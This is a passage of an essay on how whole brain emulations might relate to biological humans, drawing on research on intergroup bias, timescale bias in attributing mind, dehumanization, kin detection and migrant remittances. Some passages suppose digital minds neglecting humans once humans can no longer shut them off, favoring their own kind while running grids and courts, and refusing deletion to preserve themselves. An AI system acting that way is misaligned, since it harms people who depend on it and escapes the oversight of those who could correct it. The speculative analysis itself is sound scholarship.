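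*Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Pechar and Kranton, 2017) reviewed 84 minimal group experiments to find what increased discrimination. How strongly people identified with their group was among the most consistent influences, and people identified more strongly with a group they had chosen. Most early emulations would remember choosing to be scanned, and so would all their copies. Talk of loyalty or competition also increased discrimination, while reminders of equality reduced it. The evidence on whether low-status groups discriminate more was mixed. Most participants were white, middle-class Westerners, many of them students. In *PSA008*, the Psychological Science Accelerator plans to test minimal groups in more than 50 nations and compare the effect with favoritism toward a first cousin and a fellow citizen.

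Emulations also couldn't leave their group. Tajfel and Turner argued that people who are dissatisfied with their group's position will try to move to a better-placed group if they think they can. If they think they can't, they are more likely to act together to improve their own group's position. A biological human could in principle become an emulation, but an emulation whose brain was destroyed in scanning couldn't become biological again. If emulations had low status, they couldn't escape it by changing groups. They might still accept that status for a long time, as Tajfel and Turner noted subordinate groups often do as long as the arrangement seems legitimate and they can't imagine another.

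Rejection by biological humans would make emulations more likely to see themselves as a separate group. In 1999 Nyla Branscombe, Michael Schmitt and Richard Harvey proposed the rejection-identification model. Black Americans who saw prejudice against them as pervasive tended to have lower well-being, but they also identified more strongly with other Black Americans, which made up for part of the loss. Those results were correlations, and people who identify strongly with a group may also notice more prejudice. In *Rebels With a Cause* (2001), Jolanda Jetten and colleagues tested the idea experimentally on people with body piercings. Those who were led to expect discrimination from the mainstream identified more with other pierced people. They may be a closer parallel to emulations because they joined their group by choosing to alter their bodies.

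There is only indirect evidence on whether biological humans would reject emulations. In *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (2018), Michael Laakasuo and colleagues ran four studies in which 952 people judged stories about a scientist transferring his mind to a new medium. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters or cared a lot about purity condemned the transfer more, and people familiar with science fiction approved of it more. In a follow-up, *The Dark Path to Eternal Life* (2021), Laakasuo's group found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain, were more approving.

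These studies measured attitudes to the act of uploading, which may not predict how people would treat emulations. Someone who finds the procedure repulsive might still welcome an emulated aunt, especially after talking to her, and people who approve of uploading might be comfortable with owning an emulation. But if disgust drives much of the opposition, arguments about safety or economics probably won't remove it. The findings on Machiavellianism might also give biological humans a reason, fair or not, to distrust people who volunteered to be uploaded.

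An essay on AI and ethics, *3. Uploading*, proposes that all the copies of a person should share that person's one vote. This would keep one person's many copies from outvoting a town, but it would also give every copied emulation the same complaint against the biological electorate.

### What would keep them attached to other groups

A new emulation would remember a nationality, a religion, a profession and a family, all of which it would share with many biological humans. Psychologists call a category cross-cutting when it groups together people whom another category divides. In a 1978 study that Brown describes, Jean-Claude Deschamps and Willem Doise had boys and girls play games around a table. Both the boys and the girls thought their own sex had done better. In another session, the experimenters gave red pens to half the boys and half the girls and blue pens to everyone else, and pointed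 out that there was now a red group and a blue group. The bias between boys and girls disappeared.

This remedy does not always work, because outside the laboratory one category often dominates. Cantonese children in Hong Kong liked Indian children of their own sex at least as much as Cantonese children of the opposite sex. In Bangladesh, Muslims and Hindus rated people of their own religion positively whatever their nationality or language. In laboratory studies, people also tended to be more biased against those who shared neither category with them. A Muslim emulation might therefore remain close to biological Muslims but see biological Hindus as doubly foreign.

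Cross-cutting also requires emulations and biological humans to belong to some of the same groups. If laboratories scanned people from many countries, religions and social classes, every emulation would share some of these groups with biological humans. If most emulations were copies of a few hundred people, as Hanson expects, they would come disproportionately from certain professions and perhaps from a few rich countries, so emulations would also tend to be educated and well connected. Each further difference would reinforce the division between emulations and biological humans. Emulations' ties to their old groups might also fade over long stretches of subjective time, as their attachment to relatives might.

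Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio took another approach, the common in-group identity model. In a 1989 experiment with colleagues, they formed pairs of three-person groups and encouraged some pairs to see themselves as one group of six by mixing up the seats and giving everyone a shared name. Bias between the original groups fell, mainly because people thought better of the former outsiders. When they instead encouraged people to see themselves as six individuals, bias also fell, but mainly because people thought less of their former teammates.

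"Human" is the obvious group for emulations and biological humans to share, and the presence of powerful AI systems would make it fit better, as in the hospital example. But both sides would have to accept it. An emulation that was told it was human might reasonably ask why its employer could switch it off. If biological humans defined humanity by birth, breathing and a heartbeat, emulations would be poor examples of it.

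How much would it matter that emulations are so visibly different? In *Can Race Be Erased?*, Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2001) proposed that people keep track of alliances, and notice race mainly because it often predicts who sides with whom. They showed participants photographs of Black and white basketball players from two racially mixed teams, each paired with a remark from an argument between the teams. Participants then took a surprise test on who had said what. Their mistakes revealed how they had categorized the players, because people mix up individuals they have grouped together.

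When only the remarks showed who was on which team, participants mostly mixed up players of the same race with each other. When the teams also wore shirts of different colors, participants mixed up teammates more often and players of the same race considerably less often. This shift took less than four minutes. A similar change did much less to stop people from categorizing by sex.

If people treat being emulated as they treated race in this study, it would matter less wherever emulations and biological humans clearly worked in mixed teams. If they treat it more like sex, they would keep noticing it whatever the alliances. An emulation running at human speed might look like anyone else on a video call, which makes the first outcome more likely. A thousandfold difference in speed would be much harder to overlook, and might affect whether emulations see slow humans as thinking beings at all.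 The experiment also measured what people remembered rather than how they treated each other, and people can remember somebody's race without discriminating.

Finally, emulations would have reasons to dislike each other. *3. Uploading* stresses that emulations would no more share goals than people do now. An emulated contract lawyer undercut by a cheaper lineage might well prefer a biological client to her emulated rivals. In *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, Michael Ulrich imagines a conflict over electricity between emulations with mechanical bodies, who want it for building roads, and a merged mind that wants it for computing. Loyalties would probably form around lineages, firms and ways of life, and biological humans would be useful allies to some of these groups.

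### From favoritism to hostility

An emulation could give other emulations the better jobs and still wish biological humans well. Marilynn Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argued that psychologists had too often treated love of one's own group and hatred of others as inseparable. In her view, people become attached to groups because they need reliable partners, most discrimination consists of keeping help and trust for those partners, and hostility toward outsiders needs a further cause.

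Later research mostly supports her. Balliet and colleagues attributed the favoritism in their 212 experiments to a wish to help the in-group rather than harm the out-group, and Romano and colleagues found the same between nations. The Bristol boys are harder to classify, because they accepted a smaller sum for their own side to keep the other side from getting ahead.

Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) separated the two motives in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate"*. Players in two teams of three could keep their money, pay it into a fund that helped their teammates, or pay it into a second fund that helped their teammates equally but also took money from the other team. Harming the other team cost nothing extra, yet people paid very little into the harmful fund. When teammates could talk beforehand, they paid more into the harmless one.

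Several things can turn favoritism into hostility, including a belief that the out-group is immoral. Pechar and Kranton found that discrimination increased when experimenters presented the out-group as immoral or unfair, which may make people want to punish it. Emulations would have strong grounds to believe this about biological humans if even a few owners had enslaved or tortured copies. Biological humans might believe the same about all emulations after one lineage committed a spectacular crime.

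A contest that only one side can win is even more dangerous. In the 1950s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took boys from similar backgrounds to summer camps, divided them into teams and had the teams compete. In some of the studies, the organizers let the boys make friends first, then put friends on opposing teams. Tajfel and Turner noted how easily those friendships broke down. An emulation's affection for biological friends might fail in the same way if the two groups were competing for the same electricity or for control of the same machines. But an emulation's friendships might be harder to break, because some could go back forty years, while the boys had known each other only for days.

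People resent a loss less when they see it as legitimate. Tajfel and Turner described cases in which the losers of a contest they considered fair accepted the result, and sometimes thought better of the winners. Biological humans who lost their jobs to emulations through open competition, and received a share of the profits, might complain without becoming hostile. They would find the same loss much harder to accept if it followed a secret deal between a government and a data center operator.

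Emulations could do serious harm without being hostile. In Romano and colleagues' experiment, favoritism amounted to about 0.3 of a unit out of 10, and nobody's life depended on it. If emulations came to run most banks, courts and power grids, the same mild preference could affect millions of decisions a day, and biological humans who always came second might be unable to get a loan, a hearing or enough electricity.

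## Would fast emulations still see slow humans as thinking beings?

Emulations could neglect biological humans without disliking them, especially if biological humans hardly seemed to think. A large difference in speed could give that impression, because everything a biological human does would seem slower to a fast emulation.

| What the biological human does | As an emulation at 5 times human speed experiences it | As an emulation at 1,000 times experiences it |
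|---|---|---|
| Says one word (0.4 seconds) | 2 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Takes ten seconds to answer | 50 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Talks for ten minutes | 50 minutes | 7 days |
| Replies to a message a day later | 5 days | 2.7 years |
| Walks at 1.35 meters a second | 27 centimeters a second | 1.35 millimeters a second |

At five times human speed, an emulation would find a biological colleague tedious but recognizably a person. At 1,000 times, it couldn't follow live speech. A voice vibrating 200 times a second would reach it as one vibration every five seconds, far too low to hear, and the speaker would seem to walk at about the pace of a snail. Biological humans would have the opposite problem, since an emulation at that speed would get through an eight-hour working day in 29 seconds.

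### How speed affects the perception of mind

People seem to see less mind in things that move much faster or slower than they do. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner named this tendency timescale bias and tested it in four studies (*Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, 2007).

In the first study, 240 people, most of them undergraduates, marked on a line how fast things move and how much of a mind each appears to have. They were split into three groups, which together rated 22 targets, including sloths, hummingbirds, wolves, sunflowers and rocks. The further a target's speed was from a human's, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups. The weight of an animal's brain didn't predict its rating. But the researchers had chosen the animals themselves, and people have opinions about animals such as cats and sloths that are unrelated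 to speed.

The second study therefore used unfamiliar things. Sixty-three students watched nine short films of robots, moving shapes and action figures, including a plastic Godzilla. Each student saw three films at a medium speed that matched the rhythm of a human walk, three slowed to 0.07 to 0.45 times that speed, and three sped up to 2.5 to 8 times that speed. They rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent each figure seemed. The medium films got the highest ratings and the fast ones the lowest.

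The third study is closer to the case of emulations, because the students were judging other people. Forty-nine students watched pedestrians on a busy city street walking at about 0.67, 1.35 or 2.03 meters a second, then rated how competent, intelligent and smart each one seemed and how much each seemed to have a mind. Pedestrians walking at 1.35 meters a second, the normal pace for a city of that size, were rated highest. The slowest were rated lowest, though presumably no student believed they had no mind.

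In the fourth study, 94 students watched a cartoon of a purple blob oozing down a street and eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in every version, but the cartoon people behind it moved at its pace, a third of its pace, or 3.3 times its pace. Students rated the blob as having the most mind when the people moved at its pace. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings, and only just reached statistical significance.

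### Whose pace would count as normal?

The students must have judged the blob's speed by comparison with the people around it, because the blob moved at the same speed in all three versions. They also had the same amount of time to watch it in each version, so the effect doesn't come from slow things being boring or fast things being hard to follow. An emulation would presumably also judge speed by comparison, but it could compare biological humans with more than one thing.

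A fast emulation might take its own pace as the norm. In a virtual city, everyone it met would walk and talk at a speed that felt ordinary, and a biological human on a camera feed would look almost motionless. Morewedge and colleagues think people probably judge by local norms, such as the pace of their own group. They suggest that groups with different paces, such as teenagers and the elderly, may underrate each other's mental abilities for this reason.

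Alternatively, the emulation might still judge biological humans by the human pace it remembers, and see them as ordinary people filmed in slow motion. A tennis player doesn't look stupid in a slow-motion replay, and the replay can make it easier to see what she was trying to do.

A pretest for the blob study gives this second possibility some support. The researchers asked 32 people who weren't in the main experiment about the cartoon humans in the background. These viewers noticed that the humans moved at different speeds in different versions, but credited them with about the same amount of mind. Within each version, all the humans had sped up or slowed down together. Similarly, nobody would stand out to an emulation watching a street full of biological humans. The emulation might credit a biological human with less mind if it saw just one, on a screen in a meeting of fast emulations.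 However, 32 people in three groups are too few to show that speed made no difference.

The experiments cover the slow-and-costly case reasonably well. At five times human speed, an emulation would see people moving at a fifth of their normal pace, and they would see it moving at five times theirs. Both speeds fall within the range of the robot films. At 1,000 times human speed, a biological human would look 70 times slower than the slowest of those films, and an emulation would look 125 times faster than the fastest. Nobody has tested differences this large. Morewedge and colleagues made sure that viewers could still recognize every action, but a three-second handshake would seem to last 50 minutes to a fast emulation. The bias might become much stronger at that speed. It might also disappear, because an emulation could stop judging biological humans by their movement, just as people don't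 take a friend's stillness in a photograph as evidence that she has no mind.

### Less mind, or just less liking?

The original ratings of pedestrians covered only positive traits, such as "intelligent" and "competent", so a high rating could mean that people saw more mind in a pedestrian or that they just liked the person more. In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) proposed a way to distinguish the two. If people see more mind in someone who walks at a normal pace, they should think that person more capable of scheming, but if they just like the person more, they should think them less scheming.

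Ninety-six students watched the same films of pedestrians and rated each person on 16 traits, from 1 to 7. Normal walkers scored higher on good traits such as creative and loyal, averaging 4.59, against 4.24 for slow walkers and 4.12 for fast ones. They scored lower on bad traits such as deceptive and irritable, averaging 3.92, against 4.21 for slow walkers and 4.46 for fast ones. This pattern would be expected if the students simply liked normal walkers more. But general feelings about the walker accounted for 63% of the link between unusual speed and bad traits and only 22% of the link with good ones, so liking may not be the whole explanation. All the walkers were human, so the experiment doesn't show how speed affects ratings of robots or animals.

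Students rated slow walkers as lonelier, more nervous and less helpful than people walking at a normal speed, but just as clever, so the ratings of individual traits don't suggest that people see the slow as mindless. The students saw fast walkers as impatient, critical and scheming. If this carries over to emulations, biological humans might distrust a fast emulation more than it would look down on them.

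Another difficulty is that few people walk as slowly or as quickly as the pedestrians in the original films. *Attributing Mind to Others* (Zhuzha, 2011), an undergraduate thesis at Union College, tested more ordinary speeds. Sixty-four students watched an actor walk down an empty street at 3.92, 4.66 or 5.72 kilometers an hour, compared with roughly 2.4, 4.9 and 7.3 in the originals. The average ratings of mind were 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of 7, so speed made no clear difference. The sample was small enough to miss a weak effect, but the earlier results may depend on walkers who looked odd beside everyone else.

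Zhuzha also asked the students to imagine a typical slow walker and a typical fast one. They rated the fast one about a third of a point higher on having a mind, but they didn't apply this stereotype to the actor in front of them. An emulation might hold a low opinion of "slow people" in general and still take a particular slow person seriously.

The evidence suggests that moderate differences in speed cause a slight coolness between strangers who know nothing else about each other. An emulation would know much more. It would remember decades of thinking at human speed, and it would understand that its sister had not stopped thinking when the emulation sped up. It is unclear whether that knowledge would still affect its behavior after centuries of subjective time, when its years at human speed were a tiny part of its life.

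The answer might depend largely on whether the emulation needed to know what biological humans were thinking. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that people attribute minds to things when doing so helps to predict them, and that there is little point in wondering about the motives of something you can easily get around. In an experiment Zhuzha describes, Adam Waytz and colleagues offered some participants money for predicting a robot's next actions, and those participants credited the robot with more human-like mental states than people who had no reason to predict it. As long as biological humans could cut off the electricity, an emulation would have a good reason to think about their intentions. It would have less reason once they could no longer affect it, which is when they would most need its consideration.

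### Two ways of denying someone's humanity

Seeing less mind in people is one form of dehumanization, which means regarding people as lacking some or all of the qualities that make someone fully human. The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two kinds. In animalistic dehumanization, people deny others the qualities that are supposed to separate humans from animals, such as rationality and self-restraint. In mechanistic dehumanization, people deny others warmth and emotion and see them as cold, like robots.

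Emulations and biological humans could easily dehumanize each other in different ways. Emulations might regard biological humans as slow creatures ruled by hunger and hormones, while biological humans might regard emulations as machines that imitate feelings. A biological human who grants that an emulation is brilliant could still dehumanize it, in Haslam's sense, by denying that it has real feelings.

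Researchers measure dehumanization in several ways. Some ask people whether members of a group can plan, feel pain or love. Others ask directly how human the group is. The best-known blunt measure is the Ascent scale, which Nour Kteily and colleagues introduced in 2015. As Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, participants look at the "Ascent of Man" picture, in which five silhouettes progress from an ancestor on all fours to an upright human, and rate how "evolved" a group is. In one version the ratings run from 0 (not at all human) to 100 (fully human).

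People in some countries have rated high-status foreigners as human as themselves, or more so, while still feeling colder toward them. Biological humans might likewise resent successful emulations without thinking them inferior. Emulations might want to rate themselves beyond the last figure on the scale, which the scale doesn't allow.

### Would seeing less mind lead to violence?

Psychologists long assumed that dehumanizing people makes it easier to hurt them, because it removes the inhibition against hurting fellow humans. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) argued that this explains instrumental violence but not moral violence. People commit instrumental violence to get something, and the victim's suffering is a side effect. They commit moral violence because they think the victim deserves it, so they want the victim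 to be able to feel the punishment and understand the reason for it.

The three psychologists defined dehumanization as failing to see another's mind, which makes their work especially relevant to timescale bias. They ran five experiments with American volunteers online:

1. The less mind people saw in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals, the more they approved of sweatshop goods and animal testing (*r* = −0.39). Seeing less mind in murderers and enemy soldiers had no relation to approval of executing or killing them (*r* = −0.01).
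2. People who saw less mind in Iraqi civilians approved more of drone strikes that killed civilians as collateral damage (*r* = −0.34). There was no such link for strikes on terrorists.
3. Participants imagined a chance to break a stranger's thumb for $2 million. On a scale of 1 to 7, their willingness averaged 4.64 if they read only that he was "a man", and 3.90 if they read that he was John, who was imaginative but insecure. When the reason was that he recruited poor women into prostitution, the description made no difference.
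4. People who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 then rated the stranger as less human than people who imagined no harm. Those who imagined doing it as a punishment did not.
5. When the stranger was asleep, people who imagined punishing him rated him as more human than people who imagined no harm. Payment had no such effect.

The third experiment tests cause and effect most directly, but the difference between the two motives wasn't quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.086). All five experiments also rely on what people said about imaginary or distant harm, though their results agree fairly well. The fourth raises the possibility that profiting from harm to biological humans would lead an emulation to see less mind in them afterward, whatever it had thought before.

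If Rai and colleagues are right, timescale bias would make emulations careless toward biological humans rather than hateful. Suppose a city of fast emulations wanted a river to cool its computers, and a biological town downstream drank from it. The emulations would gain nothing from the town's suffering, but they might give it little weight if they thought of the residents as hardly conscious. By contrast, an emulation that had escaped from slavery and wanted revenge on its former owner would want him to know exactly what was happening to him, and it might slow down to make sure he did.

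### The dispute over dehumanization

Other critics doubt that dehumanization explains much violence of any kind. In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis*, the psychologist Harriet Over (2021) argued that even in the most notorious cases, people don't treat their victims as they would treat animals or objects. Propagandists compare a hated group to rats or lice, but they also accuse its members of treason and crime, which only humans can commit. People deny such groups some human qualities but still attribute others to them.

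The Hedgehog Review's *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2021) links this to an earlier objection by the philosopher Kate Manne, who thinks dehumanization theory exaggerates how much recognizing people as human makes us treat them decently. Her point also applies to emulations. Someone who threatens an emulation with pain is relying on its ability to feel pain, so an owner like the ones Caplan describes could be entirely convinced that his workers had minds and exploit that.

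Defenders of the theory replied in the same journal. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called Over's version of it a straw man. They argued that someone can see a group as less human than their own without believing that its members are literally animals, because dehumanization is a matter of degree, and that no serious researcher claims it always leads to harm. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, thought Over had mostly attacked an exaggerated theory but had raised questions that the field needed to answer.

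One of those questions is whether people who call a group subhuman are just saying they dislike it. Landry and colleagues combined existing research on 128,022 people. Support for violence correlated more strongly with blatant dehumanization (0.35) than with dislike (0.16), and dislike barely predicted it once they accounted for dehumanization. However, most of the older studies measured only mild dislike, such as cold feelings, and nearly all the data came from the United States, Britain and Germany.

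They therefore surveyed another 3,773 people, including Russians and Ukrainians during their war, Israelis and Palestinians a month after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and Hindus and Muslims in India. This time they also asked about hatred, disgust and whether the other side was immoral. Dehumanization still predicted support for extreme violence in all seven samples. The researchers then went back to 1,180 participants who had placed the other group at 70 or below on the Ascent scale and asked whether they had meant it literally; 59 percent said yes.

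Finally, they tried to change people's minds by having some of 753 Americans read an article and watch videos in which Russian soldiers expressed remorse or described disobeying orders. These participants dehumanized Russian soldiers less than a group that saw nothing (*d* = 0.48), were less supportive of war crimes against them (*d* = 0.40), and disliked them less. A statistical analysis suggested that the change in dehumanization mattered more than the change in dislike, but because participants answered all the questions in one sitting, the analysis can't prove which change caused which. All three parts of this research measured support for violence, and many people who support violence in a survey would never commit it.

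Landry and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from using one word both for overlooking someone's mental capacities, which they call mind denial, and for declaring a group subhuman. Mind denial is subtler, and their strong results concern only declaring a group subhuman. Timescale bias is at most a form of mind denial. It could make emulations indifferent to biological humans, but the evidence doesn't show that it would lead them to call biological humans subhuman or support killing them. That would probably require something more, such as believing that biological humans were depraved or dangerous.

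### Hiding the difference in speed

Emulations and biological humans could avoid much of the problem by communicating in ways that hide how fast each side thinks. A written message reads the same whether its author spent a second or a week on it. The studies of timescale bias all dealt with how fast something moves, so they provide no evidence that the bias affects how people judge the author of a letter.

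An emulation would still have to wait for a written reply. If a biological human took an hour to answer, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would wait about 42 days, roughly as long as a letter might once have taken to cross an ocean. People who wrote such letters didn't conclude that their correspondents were mindless. But they had to say everything at once, without interruptions or quick corrections, and an emulation in the same position could easily let the correspondence lapse.

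Recordings would restore the voice and face. A biological human could talk to a camera for ten minutes, and software could play the recording to the emulation at a pace that felt normal. The emulation would have to wait a week for it, but would then see a person talking normally. An article and recorded videos changed Americans' views of Russian soldiers, which suggests that people can come to see others as more human without meeting them live.

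An emulation could also slow down to human speed, where it could have a normal conversation and would cost less to run. The main drawback would be absence from its own society. During a one-hour meeting with a biological client, its fast colleagues would live through six weeks, and it would return to find projects finished and friends with new concerns. Few busy emulations would do this often. Some might retire to slow speeds permanently, and others might send a slowed copy to the meeting. The copy would then get to know the client, while the original might only read its report.

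In the slow-and-costly case, hardware limits would keep the speed difference small, and an emulation could run at human speed whenever it was with humans. A biological colleague who met it only then might never notice that it could run faster.

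## Would attachment to human relatives fade?

An emulation could be quite sure that its biological sister has a mind and still drift away from her. On its first day, it would love the same people as the person who was scanned. It's harder to say how much of that love would remain after several lifetimes of seeing little of them, or after the emulation had been copied hundreds of times.

### Hamilton's rule

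In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained why animals often help relatives at a cost to themselves. Segal, Montoya and Becker (2018), in *Twins Reared Apart and Twins in Families*, put the reasoning simply: a gene that inclines its carrier to help others can spread if those others are likely to carry copies of the same gene. Natural selection favors helping when

*rB* > *C*

where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the recipient (both counted in surviving offspring) and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a parent or full sibling *r* is 0.5, for a half sibling 0.25, for a first cousin 0.125 and for an identical twin 1.

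Suppose that sharing food in a famine leaves a woman with one fewer surviving child on average and the person she feeds with three more. If that person is her full sister, *rB* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one child she loses, so selection favors sharing. If it is her half sister, *rB* is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so selection favors keeping the food. If it is her identical twin, selection favors sharing whenever the twin gains more children than she loses.

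If we measure relatedness by the DNA of the person scanned, two copies of one person are as closely related as identical twins. On a simple reading of the rule, an emulation should therefore care about a fellow copy twice as much as about its biological sister, and eight times as much as about a cousin. If there were a thousand copies, its combined concern for them would far outweigh its concern for its sister.

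But Hamilton's rule is about which tendencies spread through biological reproduction, and emulations don't reproduce that way. People also don't calculate the rule in their heads. Our ancestors couldn't see genes, so they could only respond to signs that somebody was probably a relative. An emulation would inherit those responses whether or not they still made evolutionary sense.

### What makes a sister feel like a sister

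*The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) looked for these signs in over 600 people. Participants reported how long they had lived with each sibling, how much they helped each other, and how disgusting or wrong they found incest between siblings. Two signs predicted the answers.

The stronger one was seeing your own mother care for the sibling as a newborn, which only older siblings can have done. Those who had were more helpful toward the younger sibling (*r* = 0.32, where *r* now means an ordinary correlation), and the number of years they had lived together made almost no further difference. Among younger siblings, the years spent living together did predict helpfulness. Those years predicted it better than people's beliefs about their genetic relationship did, and they mattered even for siblings whom people knew to be step or adoptive.

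Lieberman and colleagues think the brain keeps a running estimate of how closely related each familiar person is, and uses it to decide whom to help and to avoid incest. The evidence is correlational, so the brain might instead be relying on some unknown cue that usually accompanies the two cues they studied. If they are right, though, the estimate is stored in the brain, and a good enough scan would copy it.

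An emulated man would therefore have both signs that his sister is kin. He would remember their mother nursing her and the sixteen years he lived with her. He would have neither sign for another copy of himself, because the copies remember the same childhood but do not appear in each other's memories of it. He would believe that they were once the same person, but beliefs were rather weak predictors in this study, so the copy might feel more like a familiar-looking stranger than a relative.

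Reunited twins are a reason to doubt this. Identical twins who grew up in separate homes have the same genes but no shared childhood. Segal, Hershberger and Arad (2003), in *Meeting One's Twin*, compared 44 identical and 33 fraternal pairs of reunited twins. The identical twins felt closer and more familiar to each other than the fraternal twins did, and twins of both kinds generally felt closer to their new-found twin than to the unrelated siblings they had grown up with. Newly reunited twins are probably in an unusual mood, and those who disliked their twin may not have volunteered. Still, something besides growing up together seems to matter, perhaps resemblance, which Lieberman and colleagues list as a possible third sign of kinship. Copies would resemble each other in their memories and sense of humor as well as their faces.

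Research on ordinary families is mixed too. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a small study, concludes that living together matters more than genetic relatedness. But *Genetic Relatedness, Emotional Closeness and Physical Aggression* cites a polygynous Mormon community where children of one father grew up in one household and still treated full and half siblings differently, despite the community's efforts to prevent it. Identical twins usually report feeling closer than fraternal twins do, but *Using Twins to Better Understand Sibling Relationships* found, based on parents' reports of their children's behavior, that identical twins were no kinder to each other than fraternal twins or ordinary siblings.

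I expect an emulation to start with a strong attachment to its sister and a weaker, more variable one to its copies. The two attachments would then develop very differently, because it might see the copies every day.

### How ties weaken

*Managing Relationship Decay* (Roberts and Dunbar, 2015) followed 25 students in an English city for 18 months, starting a few months before they left school. The students listed everyone they had a personal relationship with, 1,291 people in all, and rated how close they felt to each at the start, after nine months and at the end.

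On average, the students grew closer to their relatives and further from their friends. Of the relatives in a student's inner circle at the start (people the student would turn to in a crisis, or whose death would be devastating), 70.3% were still there at the end, compared with 48.6% of the friends. Old and close friendships weakened as much as newer ones. *The costs of family and friends* (2011), which also followed 25 students from school to university, reports that friendships suffered more than family ties when people saw less of each other.

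Meeting new people contributed more to the drift than distance did. Students who went to university in their home city lost touch with old friends about as much as those who moved away. Students who had made more new friends by the ninth month then drifted further from their old friends and their relatives, presumably because they had less time for them.

A city of emulations would be full of new people to meet. At 1,000 times human speed, 18 months of subjective time pass in 13 hours, and in that time an emulation might drop half of its close biological friends from its inner circle. Its ties to family would probably hold up better, but the study followed only 25 teenagers for 18 months, and most of them could go home to visit.

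Evidence from migration covers longer periods. Many migrants send money to relatives at home, and economists use the term "remittance decay" for the idea that they send less over time. In Pew Research Center's *Between Here and There*, 63% of Latino immigrants who had been in the United States for ten years or less sent money home, compared with 48% after 20 to 29 years and 33% after 30 years or more. The share who owned property in their home country fell much faster, from 39% among the newest arrivals to 4% among the longest settled.

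The pattern isn't universal:

- Makina and Masenge, in *The time pattern of remittances and the decay hypothesis*, found that migrants in South Africa sent more each year for about eight years, then less.
- Gounder put the peak at about 17 years for Tongans in New Zealand.
- The economist Brown (1998), in *Do migrants' remittances decline over time?*, found no support for a decline among Tongans and Western Samoans in Sydney.
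- Piotrowski and Strzelecki (2024), in *Remittance Decay among Polish Emigrants in the UK, Germany, Netherlands and Ireland*, found a decline in Germany and the United Kingdom, mixed results in Ireland and none in the Netherlands.

The money migrants send home is also a poor measure of how much they love their families. In *Remembrances of things past*, Limani and Arcand (2023) tracked 242 households in the Indian state of Kerala over 20 years. The amount migrants sent peaked when the head of the household was between 55 and 60, and again between 70 and 75. Limani and Arcand interpret the first peak as sons repaying the cost of their journey and the second as support in old age. Households with more male heirs were also more likely to receive money, which suggests that sons were competing for the inheritance. Limani and Arcand also describe an experiment with 105 Keralite workers in Qatar,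 in which a man's generosity toward others in a simple game had no overall relation to how much he sent home.

So remittances may fall because the migrant has stopped caring, the parents have died, or the debt is paid. The second peak in Kerala is encouraging because it suggests that people can still respond to a parent's need after decades away. But even the longest of these studies covers at most one human lifetime. A fast emulation would reach the thirty-year mark in 11 days, while one running at five times human speed would take six years.

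### One mother, a thousand sons

Copying creates a problem that no migrant has had. If a widow's only son becomes an emulation, and is then copied until there are a thousand of him, they will all remember the same childhood and have the same mother. She would have to divide the time she once had for one son among a thousand.

Say she gives them two hours a day, in calls of one hour each, and takes them in turn.

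| Number of copies | Calendar time between a copy's calls | As a copy at 5 times human speed experiences it | As a copy at 1,000 times experiences it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 hours | 2.5 days | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 5 days | 25 days | 14 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 years | 7 years | 1,370 years |

If she lives another 20 years, each of the thousand copies gets about 15 calls with her. This problem hardly arises in the slow-and-costly case, because a thousand copies would cost $40 million an hour. A handful of copies could each have a fairly normal relationship with her.

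The mother could record one message for all 1,000 copies of her son. That would keep them informed, but Roberts and Dunbar found that women kept friendships close by talking and men by doing things together, and a recorded message involves neither conversation nor shared activity. Alternatively, the family could choose one copy to stay in touch with her. Hanson assumed something like this when he let the original keep the spouse and the possessions, and he wondered which copies would get Christmas cards. The other 999 would remember loving her just as much, but they would have lost her on their first day, while she was alive and talking to someone exactly like them. Each would be best understood by the other 998, so the loss might bring the copies closer to each other.

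The mother might benefit financially. If each of her thousand sons sent her $10 a month, she would have $10,000 a month. But each son might also neglect her, for example by ignoring her birthday because he assumed that one of the others had remembered it.

Another problem with relying on family love is that it would cover few people. The students in Roberts and Dunbar's study listed an average of about 52 people, 20 of them relatives. If most emulations were copies of 300 people, as in Hanson's scenario, and each of the 300 had a circle of that size, the emulations would have personal ties to about 15,600 biological humans, or roughly one person in half a million. Making another billion copies of the same 300 people wouldn't increase that number. Everyone else would benefit only if an emulation's love for its own relatives made it kinder to other biological humans.

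New relatives could be born after the scan, for example if the sister had a baby. Segal, Montoya and Becker surveyed 470 twins and found that identical twins felt closer to their twin's children than fraternal twins did. They attribute this to shared genes, but it might also be because people who are closer to a sibling see more of the sibling's children. If so, an emulation's attachment to new children in the family would depend on whether it had stayed close to their parents.

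### Lineages that sacrifice their members

The drift away from relatives described so far is accidental. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favor something more deliberate, a "superorganism" made up of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims, rather like bees in a hive.

The sacrifice Shulman had in mind is mostly deletion. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored, and they don't work at all while asleep. A lineage could save a copy's state at its best moment. For each short task, it would start a fresh copy from that state, delete it afterward and give the computer to the next one. Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour, but an emulation that wanted to go on living would refuse to take part.

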